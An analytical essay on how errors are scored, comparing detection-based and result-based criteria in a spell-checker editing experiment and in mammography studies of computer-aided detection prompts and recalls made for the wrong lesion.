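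The rest of the table supports the same conclusion. For both measures of ability, F is larger with result-based scoring on the easy passages and with detection-based scoring on the difficult ones. This suggests that result-based scoring is not simply the better way to find this kind of effect, since it should then have produced the larger F on the difficult passages too.

The 0.952 correlation shows that people with many errors by one criterion usually had many by the other. It doesn't show that the two criteria are nearly interchangeable, because a correlation is unaffected by a constant gap. It would be just as high if everyone had five more errors by detection than by result. It also compares totals, in which harmless changes and failed repairs cancel out.

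Even when the two criteria are highly correlated, a small effect found with one may not appear with the other. Suppose the correlation is also about 0.95 within a single easy passage, where the standard deviation of the error counts is around 3, and that the counts by detection are about as spread out as those by result. Then H − F would vary from person to person with a standard deviation of about 0.9 words, which is more than the average difference of 0.68 errors between the two thresholds on easy passages. The two criteria can therefore rank editors similarly but give different results for which threshold is better for a particular editor.

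### Two problems with the measure of editing ability

Gadala and colleagues calculated editing ability from errors scored by result, and both columns of the table use that measure. The detection tests therefore show whether ability scored by result predicts errors scored by detection. A full comparison would also include editing ability calculated by detection.

The other problem is that the editing score includes the very errors it is supposed to explain. Let S be a person's errors on the easy passage at the sensitive threshold and P the errors on the easy passage at the specific one. The interaction depends on whether S − P rises with the editing score, and the editing score contains S + P. For any two quantities,

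covariance of (S − P) with (S + P) = variance of S − variance of P

The published standard deviations are 3.13 for S and 2.58 for P, so the right-hand side is 3.13² − 2.58², or about 3.1. Because this is positive, people with worse editing scores will tend to look worse at the sensitive threshold, as the experiment found. That could be a real effect, since a setting that helps good editors and hurts weak ones would also spread the scores out. But the same pattern would appear if scores at the sensitive threshold contained more random variation. The errors on the difficult passages, which also count toward the editing score, could strengthen or weaken this pattern.

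The 30% figure has the same weakness, because the "better editors" are people with few errors overall, including on the two passages being compared. The dictation score does not have this problem, and with that score the interaction on easy passages was not significant by either criterion.

Other choices in the analysis changed the p-values at least as much as the scoring rule did. In the thesis, Gadala divided participants into two groups at the average score, while the 2021 analysis used each person's exact score. With result scoring in both analyses, the p-value for the interaction on easy passages went from .004 in the thesis to .040 in 2021 for editing ability, and from .301 to .098 for dictation.

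The experiment was also small for the effect Gadala expected. She calculated that 47 participants would be enough to find a large effect, like one in an earlier study that compared people with and without a spell-checker. She expected a smaller difference between two settings of the same tool, and estimated that finding a medium-sized effect would take about 125 people. The non-significant results under detection-based scoring are therefore weak evidence that there was no effect.

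The experiment supports the fairly modest claim that the best threshold probably depends on some combination of ability and difficulty. This finding holds about equally well under both scoring rules when dictation is the measure of ability. The claim that ability and threshold interact on easy passages is fragile, because several reasonable analysis choices, including changing the scoring rule, make the interaction non-significant.

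### Why the thesis reported only results

Gadala's thesis analyzed the same experiment by result alone. One of its two reasons was that many of the harmless changes involved words that can be spelled with either an "s" or a "z", such as "organize" and "minimize". Detection scoring would have counted every such change as a false positive, and some passages contained more of these words than others, so a participant's total would have depended partly on the passage.

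Gadala describes the changes as going from "s" to "z". However, the passages in the thesis's appendix have "organizing", "recognized" and "victimized" with a "z", so many of the changes were probably from "z" to "s". The instructions may have encouraged these changes by telling participants that only British spellings would count as correct. Many people think of "organize" as American, although British dictionaries accept it. Someone who changed it to "organise" may have been following the instructions carefully, so it would be odd to treat the change as a sign of poor judgment about errors.

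Because the experimenters varied which passages went with which threshold, these changes should not have consistently favored either setting. But they would have added random variation to the detection scores, which tends to make real effects harder to find. The 2021 report, which scores by detection, does not mention the "s" and "z" words or whether the analysis left them out. These words may account for some of the weaker results by detection on the easy passages. If so, the cause was a poor choice of words, not the criterion, and an evaluator could fix it by ignoring changes between accepted spellings.

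The other reason came from mammography, where researchers had found that readers sometimes recalled a woman with cancer because of something other than the cancer. Gadala argued that performance should be judged by the outcome, because such a recall could leave the cancer undiscovered, just as a failed repair leaves a word misspelled. This is a reason to care about results, but it does not make them a good measure of whether people noticed the errors.

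Neither the thesis nor the 2021 report gives the number of failed repairs or harmless changes, though the thesis mentions "many" changes between "s" and "z". Without these counts, readers can't tell how much each contributed to the difference between the two columns, or how many of the roughly 30 false negatives per person were words the participant had tried to fix.

### Unnoticed errors and unknown spellings

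Those missing counts would help decide between the processing-deficit hypothesis (people fail to notice errors) and the knowledge-deficit hypothesis (people do not know the right spelling). Both predict false negatives under result-based scoring, but a failed repair fits only the knowledge-deficit hypothesis, because the person tried to change the word.

Figueredo and Varnhagen tested these ideas in 2004, in an experiment that Gadala summarizes. They put common misspellings of word endings into student essays. Some misspellings did not sound right ("incredibul"), while others broke a spelling convention ("decisian") or the rules for building words ("extention"). Participants first corrected a copy with no marks, then a copy with every error marked. They could correct most of the errors they detected. But when working on the unmarked copy, average spellers failed to detect a third of the errors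 they later corrected in the marked one. Earlier research had found a larger gap, with writers failing to correct 48% of the errors they knew how to fix.

These findings favor the processing-deficit hypothesis, but Figueredo and Varnhagen note that when a word is marked and only one part of it could plausibly be wrong, a person may guess the correction without having known it. Scores on the marked copy can therefore overstate what people knew. Homophones are harder to guess, which may be why marks seem to have helped less in Gadala's experiment. The five weakest spellers on her dictation test corrected fewer misspellings in the easy passages at the sensitive threshold, although five people are too few to rely on. Gadala suggests they did not know why the highlighted words were wrong, how to correct them, or both. Detection scoring could separate these explanations, because someone who sees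 that a word is wrong but cannot spell the right one will often change it anyway.

*But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* reports a similar limit in a study of 64 college students. A spell-checker helped poor spellers more than good spellers when they corrected a prepared story. When the students wrote their own stories, it reduced spelling errors but not homophone errors.

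The same uncertainty affects the study that Gadala used to plan the size of her own. In 2005, Galletta and colleagues had people correct a business letter, half of them with a spelling and grammar checker and half without, and counted the errors that remained. With the checker, people with weaker verbal skills caught up with those who had stronger skills on the errors it marked, but both groups did worse on the correct words it marked than they did without it. Surprisingly, people with stronger verbal skills, who normally found more of the errors that the checker missed, did no better than the others on those errors when it was on.

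Galletta and colleagues attribute this to laziness or overreliance on the software. Gadala and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which an able user hesitates over a difficult word and takes the missing mark as evidence that it is correct. A weaker user would have missed the error anyway, so the missing mark does no harm. Both explanations assume that the stronger group left the words alone, but a count of remaining errors cannot confirm this because it treats a failed repair the same as no attempt. Detection scoring would show whether they had stopped trying to fix unmarked errors, but not whether they had stopped looking for them or had looked and been reassured by the missing mark.

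Studies that record detection and correction separately can find differences that a single score would hide. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* found that older adults were worse than younger ones at both detecting and correcting errors of grammar and meaning. The spelling results fitted earlier evidence that older people still detect errors well but have more trouble correcting them.

*Children's metacognitive awareness and self-correction of their own spelling mistakes* separated detecting errors from correcting them. 318 German-speaking primary school children wrote a dictated text, underlined the words they were unsure about, and then revised their spelling. The underlining therefore recorded their doubts regardless of whether their corrections succeeded. A spell-checker experiment with the same two stages could count a misspelled word as detected if someone underlined it but could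 not fix it and left it unchanged. The Correct Detection criterion would score that word as a miss.

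## Women with cancer recalled for the wrong lesion

In breast screening, a reader can overlook a cancer but still recall the woman because of a harmless area elsewhere. This counts as a true positive at case level, where the decision about the whole woman is scored, but as a missed cancer and a false alarm at lesion level, where the judgment of each area is scored. When a study records only the recall, researchers cannot distinguish this from a recall based on the cancer. They could in a re-analysis of one British trial, because the readers had marked on paper what worried them.

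### A trial that found no average effect

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, tested whether the ImageChecker's prompts would help readers in Britain's national screening program. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians judged the mammograms of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, which the original readers had missed and which were found between screening rounds. Each reader judged every case twice, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart and in random order.

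The prompts had no significant effect on average. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 0.76 to 0.80 both with and without them, and specificity hardly changed. In a second study, 35 readers judged 120 cases that the researchers had chosen to favor the tool. Sensitivity rose from 0.78 to 0.81, but the increase was just short of statistically significant.

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) found evidence against the obvious explanation that readers ignored the prompts. It compared each reader's two decisions about the same woman, one made with prompts and one without. For women with cancer, 422 of the 2,988 pairs of decisions differed, and the decision with prompts was better in 220 and worse in 202. Decisions improved in 147 pairs and got worse in 113 when the tool had marked the cancer, but improved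 in 73 and got worse in 89 when it had missed the cancer. This difference is significant (p = .027), although the test treats the pairs as independent when they come from only 50 readers and 60 cancers.

These counts still recorded only whether the reader recalled the woman. If a reader recalled her only with prompts, the prompt on her cancer might have helped, or the reader might have reacted to a false prompt elsewhere.

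### Matching the marks to the cancers

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the forms from the trial. On each form, readers had marked the position of anything that concerned them on a diagram of the mammograms, named the type of abnormality, and rated their suspicion from 1 to 5. An expert radiologist used biopsy reports to locate the cancers. For each case, the team traced the cancers and the tool's prompts onto a transparent sheet and laid it over each reader's form. If a reader's mark coincided with an area already on the sheet, they concluded that the reader had identified that area. If not, they traced the mark as a new area.

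According to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, this took one member of the team six months. The documents for one cancer were no longer available, which left 59. The 2008 paper gives the number of reports as 2,889, while a later handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues gives 5,839. The larger number is more plausible, because 50 readers judging 59 cancers twice would produce up to 5,900 reports.

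One weakness of the method is that a reader who saw the cancer but marked it carelessly on a small diagram could appear to have marked something else. The team planned to record doubtful marks as separate areas and note their relative positions, so that experts could judge them later. A careless mark meant for a harmless spot could also land on a cancer beside it, making it appear that the reader had found the cancer.

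They then divided the recalls of women with cancer into two groups. A recall was "true-target" if the reader had judged at least one cancer area to be suspicious or to be the most suspicious area in the mammogram. Otherwise it was "false-target". In their analyses of single areas, "suspicious" meant a rating of 3 or more.

Some recalls are hard to classify under any such rule. A reader who gave the cancer a 3 and a harmless area a 5 made a true-target recall, even if the harmless area was the main reason for it. The recall would be false-target if the rule required the cancer to be the most suspicious area. A reader who gave the cancer a 2 and a harmless area a 4 made a false-target recall despite having noticed the cancer. That recall would be true-target if the rule accepted any mark on the cancer. Alberdi and colleagues warn that another rule could give a smaller or larger figure.

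### How many recalls were for the wrong lesion

The main count leaves out 14 "obvious" cancers, for which all 50 readers recalled the woman both with and without prompts. It covers the other 45 cancers, but includes only readings for which both of the reader's forms survived.

| Decision | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| True-target recall | 1,242 | 1,254 |
| False-target recall | 196 | 196 |
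| No recall | 704 | 692 |
| Total | 2,142 | 2,142 |
| Sensitivity, counting every recall | 67.1% | 67.7% |
| Sensitivity, counting only true-target recalls | 58.0% | 58.5% |

False-target recalls accounted for 196 of the 1,438 recalls without prompts (13.6%) and 196 of the 1,450 recalls with prompts (13.5%). They made up 9.2% of all decisions about these cancers, which is also the gap between the two sensitivities.

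The scoring rule therefore has a large effect on the readers' measured performance but none on the measured benefit of the prompts. When every recall is counted, the total is 1,450 with prompts and 1,438 without. When only true-target recalls are counted, the totals are 1,254 and 1,242. Both rules show a gain of 12 decisions, or about half a percentage point. The gains match only because the number of false-target recalls was the same with and without prompts, and another tool could change that number.

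The share would probably be lower across all the cancers. Readers made about 700 recalls of the 14 obvious cancers in each condition. If all of these recalls were true-target, the share would fall from 13.5% to about 9%. The actual figure could be higher, because a cancer counted as "obvious" if every reader recalled the woman, whether or not they all identified the cancer.

Both conditions had 196 false-target recalls, but only 78 pairs of reader and cancer had one in both conditions. The other 118 recalls in each condition came from different pairs, so 314 pairs, or 15%, had a false-target recall in at least one reading. When a reader made a false-target recall in one condition, the same reader in the other condition identified the cancer about 25% of the time, made another false-target recall about 40% of the time, and did not recall the woman about 35% of the time.

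The researchers found no evidence that prompts made readers more or less likely to make false-target recalls (p = .88). Some of the changes in readers' decisions would have occurred without prompts, since experts do not always give the same answer twice. The trial cannot separate this inconsistency from the effect of the prompts, because no reader judged the same case twice under the same condition.

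The earlier case-level comparison of paired decisions found 422 changes on the cancers. If 35% of the false-target recalls in each condition became "no recall" in the other, they account for about 137 of those changes. So in roughly a third of the changes that the comparison scored as better or worse decisions, neither decision was a recall based on the cancer.

### Why readers recalled these women at all

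The trial's figures suggest that most false-target recalls happen when a reader overlooks the cancer and recalls the woman for something harmless, as readers sometimes do with healthy women. Without prompts, readers failed to make a true-target recall on 900 occasions (196 + 704), and on 22% of those they recalled the woman anyway. They also recalled 18% of the healthy women. With prompts, the figures were again 22% and 18%. The slightly higher rate for women with cancer could be due to badly placed marks, or to these women's images being more complicated.

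This would also explain why the prompts did not change the number of false-target recalls, since they did not change how often readers recalled healthy women. It also means that 13.5% is unlikely to hold for all mammogram reading. If readers had recalled only 5% of the women whose cancers they did not identify, there would have been 45 false-target recalls, or 3.5% of all recalls. Gani Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) note in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* that readers who know a test contains extra cancers may recall more women than usual. The share could therefore be much lower in ordinary screening than in the trial.

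### What prompts did to the judgment of single areas

Alberdi and colleagues also used the forms to compare how readers judged the same area with and without prompts. The expert identified 82 cancer areas on the 45 mammograms. The tool correctly prompted 48, prompted one as the wrong type of abnormality, and left 33 unmarked. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Area | Change in how often readers marked it | Change in how often they judged it suspicious |
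|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly prompted | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Cancer, unprompted or wrongly prompted | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| All cancer areas | −1.0 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Harmless area with a false prompt | +12.3 | +4.9 |

Prompts helped readers identify the cancers that the tool found and hindered them on the cancers it missed. The two effects nearly cancel, giving an average of (48 × 2.0 − 34 × 3.7) / 82, or about −0.4 points. If the effects had stayed the same size, the average would have been positive with correct prompts on 54 of the areas instead of 48. The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the harm. The confidence interval for the 2.0-point rise in suspicion extended down to 0.01 points, while the interval for the 3.7-point fall extended down to 1.2 points.

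False prompts affected readers more than true ones did. In a separate analysis by prompted area, true prompts raised the rate of suspicion by 2.8 points and false prompts by 4.9. True prompts had less room to improve decisions, because readers without them had already recalled 86% of the women whose cancers the tool could find. The much larger rise in marks on falsely prompted areas also suggests that readers examined many of these areas and dismissed them. On 279 occasions in the trial, readers also failed to recall a woman even though they could see a correct prompt on her cancer. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored* reports that in a later trial, CADET II, the reader using the tool ignored 16 correctly marked cases out of 201 cancers.

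False prompts made harmless areas look more suspicious but did not produce more false-target recalls. One reason is that these mammograms also contained a cancer, and a reader who identified it made a true-target recall whatever else they marked. The prompts may also have made readers less worried about harmless areas that the tool left unmarked, just as they made readers less worried about unmarked cancers.

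Other experiments also suggest that missing prompts affect radiologists' decisions. Alberdi and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without a prompting tool. The radiologists were more sensitive to visible cancers that the tool prompted, and when they used it, they were less likely to consider unprompted masses cancerous. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, seven radiologists missed more cancers in unprompted areas when the researchers made the prompts less accurate.

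The effects may also depend on the reader. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, scored the British trial at case level and ranked readers by sensitivity minus false-positive rate. Prompts raised the sensitivity of the 44 lower-ranked readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered that of the top six by 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones. The second effect is large but amounts to about 13 decisions out of 89, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results.

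A case-level pattern like this could come from women with cancer being recalled for the wrong lesion. The 2008 analysis makes that less likely, because it found a similar pattern in how readers judged correctly prompted cancer areas. Prompts reduced misses by up to 10 points among the less effective readers and increased them among the most effective 10 to 20%. But the 2008 analysis used the same readers and trial, so it does not independently confirm that prompts hinder the best readers.

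### Cancers that the tool missed

The trial contained few cancers that the tool had missed. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a harder set of mammograms that included 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers from the trial judged the set with prompts and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers could not tell whether the prompts had misled these readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same set without prompts. Those readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer. The 33% and 54% recall rates for women whose mammograms had no prompts also come from this set.

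Six experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where they were. From the readers' comments, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. The table covers the other 24.

| What the tool did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with prompts | Recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
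| Prompted only other areas | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Placed no prompts | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All | 24 | 61% | 73% |

The overall difference of 12 points is far larger than any in the original trial. For women whose cancers the tool had missed, readers in that trial recalled 41% when they saw its output and 43% when they did not. Part of the 12-point difference may come from differences between the two groups of readers. The researchers could not assign readers at random because they thought of the comparison only after the first group had finished. The readers with prompts recalled fewer women even when the tool had marked the cancer, and they also recalled fewer healthy women, 10% against 14%. Neither difference was significant, but both would occur if that group were more reluctant to recall anyone.

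A rough correction treats the 9-point gap on correctly prompted cancers as the general difference between the groups and subtracts it from the other gaps. This reduces the gap from 21 points to 12 for cancers with no prompts, and from 12 to 3 for cancers where the tool prompted other areas. The correction may be too large, since the 9-point gap could be due to chance, but it suggests that the complete absence of prompts did the most harm.

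The scoring may also have affected the comparison, because a recall counted as correct whichever area had worried the reader. When the tool prompted only areas other than the cancer, a false prompt could lead to a recall that counted as correct. This could not happen on mammograms without prompts. The 55% may therefore overstate how often readers who saw these prompts identified the cancer, and the 12-point difference may understate the loss in detection. The readers in both groups had marked the areas that concerned them, and in 2008 the team planned to add data from these studies to the database.

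### Later counts

Few later studies count wrong-lesion recalls directly, but several score the same readings in more than one way. The table compares these studies with the readings without prompts in the British trial.

| Study | Images | Recalled | Recalled with the cancer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, 2008 | Mammograms, 45 non-obvious cancers | 67.1% of women | 58.0% of women |
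| Onega and colleagues | Mammograms | 80% of women (median) | 67% of women (median) |
| Gani Taib and colleagues | Mammograms | 87.5% of breasts | 83.2% of cancers |
| Jones and colleagues | Short MRI scans | 86.2% of women | 85.7% of women |

In *Radiologist Agreement for Mammographic Recall by Case Difficulty and Finding Type*, Onega, Smith and colleagues (2012) tested 119 American radiologists. The typical radiologist recalled 80% of the women with cancer, but only 73% for something in the correct breast and 67% for the correct lesion. About half of the 13-point gap therefore came from recalls for the wrong breast. The design probably widened the gap, because the radiologists could record only their most significant finding. A radiologist who noticed both the cancer and a more striking harmless area would appear to have missed the cancer. The study also defined the correct lesion as the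 finding that a panel of three experts would have recalled, which is a less certain guide to the cancer's location than a biopsy.

The figures from Gani Taib and colleagues are more recent and cover far more readers, 1,258 people who took the British program's routine quality tests between 2012 and 2023. The 4.3-point difference does not directly count wrong-lesion recalls, because the 318 breasts with cancer contained 328 cancers. A reader who found only one of two cancers in a breast scored a miss for the other, even though the recall was based on a real cancer.

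The published totals limit how many recalls could have been for the wrong lesion. The average reader recalled 278 of the breasts and identified 273 of the cancers. If each of those 273 cancers was in a different breast, the reader recalled 5 breasts without identifying any cancer in them. If 10 of the 273 were second cancers in the same breast, the reader recalled 15 such breasts. Wrong-lesion recalls therefore made up about 2% to 5% of the recalled breasts. This is well below 13.5%, but the study included easy cancers, and scoring by breast leaves out women recalled for something in the other breast.

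These limits are also consistent with readers who overlook a cancer recalling the woman about as often as they would recall a woman without cancer. The average reader failed to identify any cancer in 45 to 55 of the breasts that had cancer and recalled between 11% and 27% of those, compared with 21% of the breasts without cancer.

One study counted these recalls directly, but for a different kind of scan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, Jones, Marshall and colleagues (2022) had 37 mammogram readers judge shortened MRI scans of 125 women after a day's training. Of 2,035 readings of women with cancer, 1,744 led to a correct recall, 281 to no recall, and 10 (0.6% of the recalls) to a recall for a different lesion.

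The MRI count does not fit what ordinary false alarms would produce. These readers would have recalled 27% of the healthy women, but they recalled only 3% of the women whose cancers they had not identified. If cancers stand out more on MRI, readers would miss fewer of them, but this would not explain why they so rarely recalled the women whose cancers they did miss. Perhaps any recall for the correct breast was counted as correct. The totals are consistent with this, because the 1,744 correct recalls of women would match the study's 1,776 correct recalls of breasts if readers usually found both cancers in the one woman who had cancer in each breast. The 10 cases would then be recalls for the wrong breast only.

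All of these counts depend on knowing where the cancer was. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the researchers knew which women had cancer but had no record of its location, so they used the place that most readers had marked. They dropped six cases in which fewer than 60% of the ratings agreed. If most readers mark the same harmless area, this method treats that area as the cancer and counts anyone who marked the real cancer as wrong. Even biopsy records are incomplete, because they cover only the areas that someone decided to test. Gani Taib and colleagues therefore did not score marks outside the known cancers in breasts that contained one, since some of those marks might have been on undiscovered cancers.

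## What a recall for the wrong lesion should count as

Gadala and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who recalls a woman for a problem in her left breast when the only mass is in her right. They call this recall a "Detection TP" (true positive by detection) but say it would probably become a "Result FN" (false negative by result), because a biopsy of the wrong breast would not find the cancer. The "Detection TP" label is puzzling because the radiologist did not detect the cancer.

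### Three points at which to score a recall

A recall for the wrong lesion is hard to score because a mammogram reader becomes suspicious of one area but recalls the woman. In the spell-checker experiment, by contrast, the word a participant changed was the one that looked wrong. After a recall, the work-up may find the woman's cancer or miss it. An evaluator can therefore score the reader's judgment of the lesion, the decision to recall, or the outcome of the work-up. The table gives the labels for a woman with one cancer.

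| What happens | Did the reader identify the cancer? | Did the reader recall the right woman? | Did the work-up find the cancer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for the cancer, and the work-up confirms it | True positive | True positive | True positive |
| Recall for the cancer, but the work-up dismisses it | True positive | True positive | False negative |
| Recall for a harmless area, but the work-up finds the cancer | False negative and false positive | True positive | True positive |
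| Recall for a harmless area, and the work-up misses the cancer | False negative and false positive | True positive | False negative |
| No recall | False negative | False negative | False negative |

"Detection TP" describes the decision to recall a woman who has cancer. If the target is the cancer itself, recalling her for the wrong lesion is both a miss and a false alarm. Similarly, an editor who leaves the misspelled "ellicit" alone and changes the correct word "preventive" in the same sentence makes both errors. An evaluator who checked only whether the editor had changed a sentence containing an error would record a success.

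Gadala's comparison of a recall for the wrong lesion to a failed repair fits the outcome but not what the person noticed. Someone who wrongly changes "ellicit" to "elicit" has still seen that the word is wrong. A reader who makes a false-target recall has either overlooked the cancer or looked at it and judged it harmless.

The example of the wrong breast is also only an illustration. In their 2008 paper, Alberdi and colleagues counted false-target recalls for suspicious areas in either breast, and they do not report how many of those areas were in the breast without the cancer. Some may have been close to the cancer, where further images would be more likely to show it.

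### The argument for scoring by results

Gadala's argument for scoring people by results has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters is whether someone finds the patient's cancer.
2. A recall for the wrong lesion usually fails to find it.
3. So a recall for the wrong lesion should count as a miss.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. If the work-up sometimes finds the cancer anyway, a rule based on results should count those recalls as successes and only the others as misses. When the outcomes are unknown, the most an evaluator can do is estimate them:

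Expected share of cancers found = (T × p + W × q) / N

If the work-up finds the cancer with probability p after a true-target recall and q after a false-target recall, the expected success rate is (pT + qW)/N. Here T is the number of true-target recalls, W the number of false-target recalls and N the number of decisions about women with cancer. Counting every recall as a success assumes that p and q are both 1. Counting only true-target recalls assumes that p is 1 and q is 0. For the British trial's readings without prompts, these assumptions give rates of 67.1% and 58.0%. If p were 1 and q were 0.5, the rate would be 62.6%.

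Neither p nor q can be estimated from the trial, because its readers judged old mammograms and no woman was recalled as a result of their decisions. The finding that 13.5% of recalls were false-target therefore describes what readers identified, not how many cancers a work-up missed.

The sources disagree about q. Gadala's thesis and the 2021 report both say the work-up would probably miss the cancer. Alberdi and colleagues say only that such a recall "might or might not" lead to the cancer's detection by biopsy, and that it is hard to judge whether screening should aim for such recalls.

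Gadala treats this finding as a reason to score the final result. Alberdi and colleagues instead use it to argue for scoring each lesion, because the tool is meant to help readers identify individual features, and a count of recalled women does not measure that. Both reject scoring the recall decision, but Gadala would score a later event and Alberdi and colleagues an earlier one.

### What the work-up finds

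*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* provides some evidence from ordinary screening. In it, Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues (2021) examined 2,257 women whom a screening unit in Münster, Germany, had recalled because of something on their mammograms. They matched each recalled area to the diagnosis and followed the women for 24 months. In all, 293 of the women had cancer, and the number of successful recalls differs at each scoring point.

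| What counts as a success | Women | Share of all recalls |
|---|---|---|
| The readers identified at least one cancer | 286 | 12.7% |
| The work-up found a cancer | 288 | 12.8% |
| The woman had cancer, or developed it within 24 months | 293 | 13.0% |

The readers recalled seven of the women with cancer only for harmless areas. The work-up found the cancer in two of them. The other five had interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after the work-up had found nothing.

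The work-up missed the cancer in five of the seven women, but this is weak evidence that it usually does. Four of the five interval cancers had left no sign on the screening mammogram, and the fifth had left only a minimal one. The two cancers that the work-up found were also invisible on the mammogram and showed up only on ultrasound or MRI. So only one of the seven women had a cancer that the readers could have seen and overlooked. The work-up missed it, but a single case is very little evidence about q.

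The interval cancers may have had little to do with the recalls. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women* reports 1,446 interval cancers among about 900,000 Dutch screening examinations, or 1.6 per 1,000. At that rate, about three interval cancers would be expected among the 1,969 Münster women whose work-up found no cancer. There were five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

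The true number of wrong-lesion recalls in the Münster data could be higher than seven, however, because follow-up ended after 24 months, around the time of each woman's next screening. If the readers and the work-up both missed a visible cancer and the next screening found it, the woman would probably appear in the study as healthy.

Lameijer, Coolen and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency and characteristics of contralateral breast abnormalities following recall at screening mammography*, looked specifically for cancers in the breast that had not prompted the recall. They followed 3,995 women recalled by a Dutch screening program. Doctors investigated an abnormality in that breast in 129 of the women, and 20 of these women had cancer there. Sixteen of the 20 also had cancer in the recalled breast. In the other four, the recalled lesion was harmless, so a recall for the wrong breast led to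 the discovery of a cancer.

The program reported 905 women with cancer among those recalled, but only 901 had it in the recalled lesion. It counted the other four as successes too. These cases show that wrong-breast recalls can find cancers, but not how often, because the study does not report how many women had a cancer in the other breast that the work-up missed.

The Dutch procedure explains how such discoveries happen. A radiologist first reassessed the screening mammograms of both breasts, and a surgeon or specialist nurse examined the woman. The radiologist decided whether to do further imaging. Only 42.5% of the recalled women had a biopsy, so the biopsy of the wrong breast that Gadala and colleagues describe would often not happen.

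Women whose recalled lesion proved harmless probably had a less thorough search than women whose lesion was cancer. MRI revealed the abnormality in the other breast in 23 women. Doctors ordered 14 of those MRIs because of a cancer they had already found, either to measure its extent or because it was invasive lobular cancer. A woman with a harmless lesion would not have an MRI for either reason. Work-ups also differ between countries. The one in Münster included ultrasound of both breasts, while Dutch guidelines discouraged whole-breast ultrasound.

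It is therefore more accurate to say that a work-up "might or might not" find an overlooked cancer than that it is "likely" to. The chance probably depends on whether the cancer is in the recalled breast, how visible it is, and how widely the hospital looks.

### Right lesion, wrong result

Another difficulty with scoring by results is that the work-up can fail even when the reader has identified the cancer. *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography* examines women in the Netherlands whom readers recalled twice for the same abnormality. Doctors judged it harmless at the first work-up and found cancer at the second, at least two years later. Lameijer, Voogd and colleagues (2020) found that this had happened to 98 of the 3,511 women (2.8%) with cancers detected by screening between 2007 and 2016, compared with 2.2% in the previous ten years.

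The causes arose in the hospitals. In 73 of the 98 cases, radiologists misclassified the lesion at the work-up. In 18, the biopsy was negative, nearly always because the needle missed the cancer. Six women had imaging follow-up instead of a biopsy. In the remaining case, the readers had recalled the woman for the right lesion, but a surgeon removed a different one.

If an evaluator scored the first recall by whether the work-up found the cancer, all 98 would count as misses, although the screening readers had pointed to the right place. The share of cancers with such a delay ranged from 0 to 4.8% among the hospitals, so equally good readers could also receive different scores depending on which hospital handled their recalls.

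The evaluator also has to decide how long to wait for a result, because a diagnosis that takes four months counts as a failure under a three-month limit but a success under a one-year limit. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women* used a limit of three months instead of two years, and found that confirmation came late for 4.8% of the cancers detected at women's first screening and 4.6% of those detected at later ones.

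Time also matters to patients. Among the invasive cancers with a delay of two years or more, the average size on the mammogram grew from 10.2 mm at the first recall to 17.3 mm at the second. The effect on survival is less certain, because at diagnosis these cancers were similar in size and stage to those without a delay. Lameijer and colleagues also note that screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and a woman with one of these would be better off if it were never found. The premise that finding the cancer is what matters is therefore reasonable as a general aim, but it does not hold for every cancer.

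The right label therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to judge. A health service that wants to know how many cancers its screening finds should score a wrong-lesion recall by the outcome of the work-up, since the hospitals are part of the service. A study of whether prompts help readers see cancers should count the same recall as a miss and a false alarm, even if a surgeon later finds the cancer by touch.

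### How audits and regulators treat location

Routine audits of screening usually score the examination as a whole. In the United States, radiologists follow the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Its audit chapter, *Follow Up Outcome Monitoring*, gives examples of how to classify examinations as true or false positives and negatives. According to I-O Trak's *True Positive*, a vendor's help page, a true positive is a tissue diagnosis of cancer within one year of a positive examination. A recall for further imaging counts as a positive examination.

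This definition combines the recall decision with a result, but it does not require the cancer to be where the reader saw a problem. The four Dutch women with cancer only in the other breast would count as true positives if their diagnoses came within a year. A woman whose work-up found nothing and who discovered a lump herself ten months later would also count. A woman recalled for the right lesion would not count if her diagnosis came two years later because the biopsy needle had missed the cancer.

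An audit has good reasons to use a simple definition that ignores location. Clinics can link a list of recalls to a list of cancer diagnoses much more easily than they can compare every mark with a biopsy report. If wrong-lesion recalls are as rare in practice as the Münster data suggest, ignoring location will barely change a clinic's totals. Location matters more in a test set with many difficult cancers, because readers overlook more of them and recall more of the women for something else. PERFORMS, the British program's quality test, can also be scored by location, which let researchers compare recalled breasts with correctly identified cancers.

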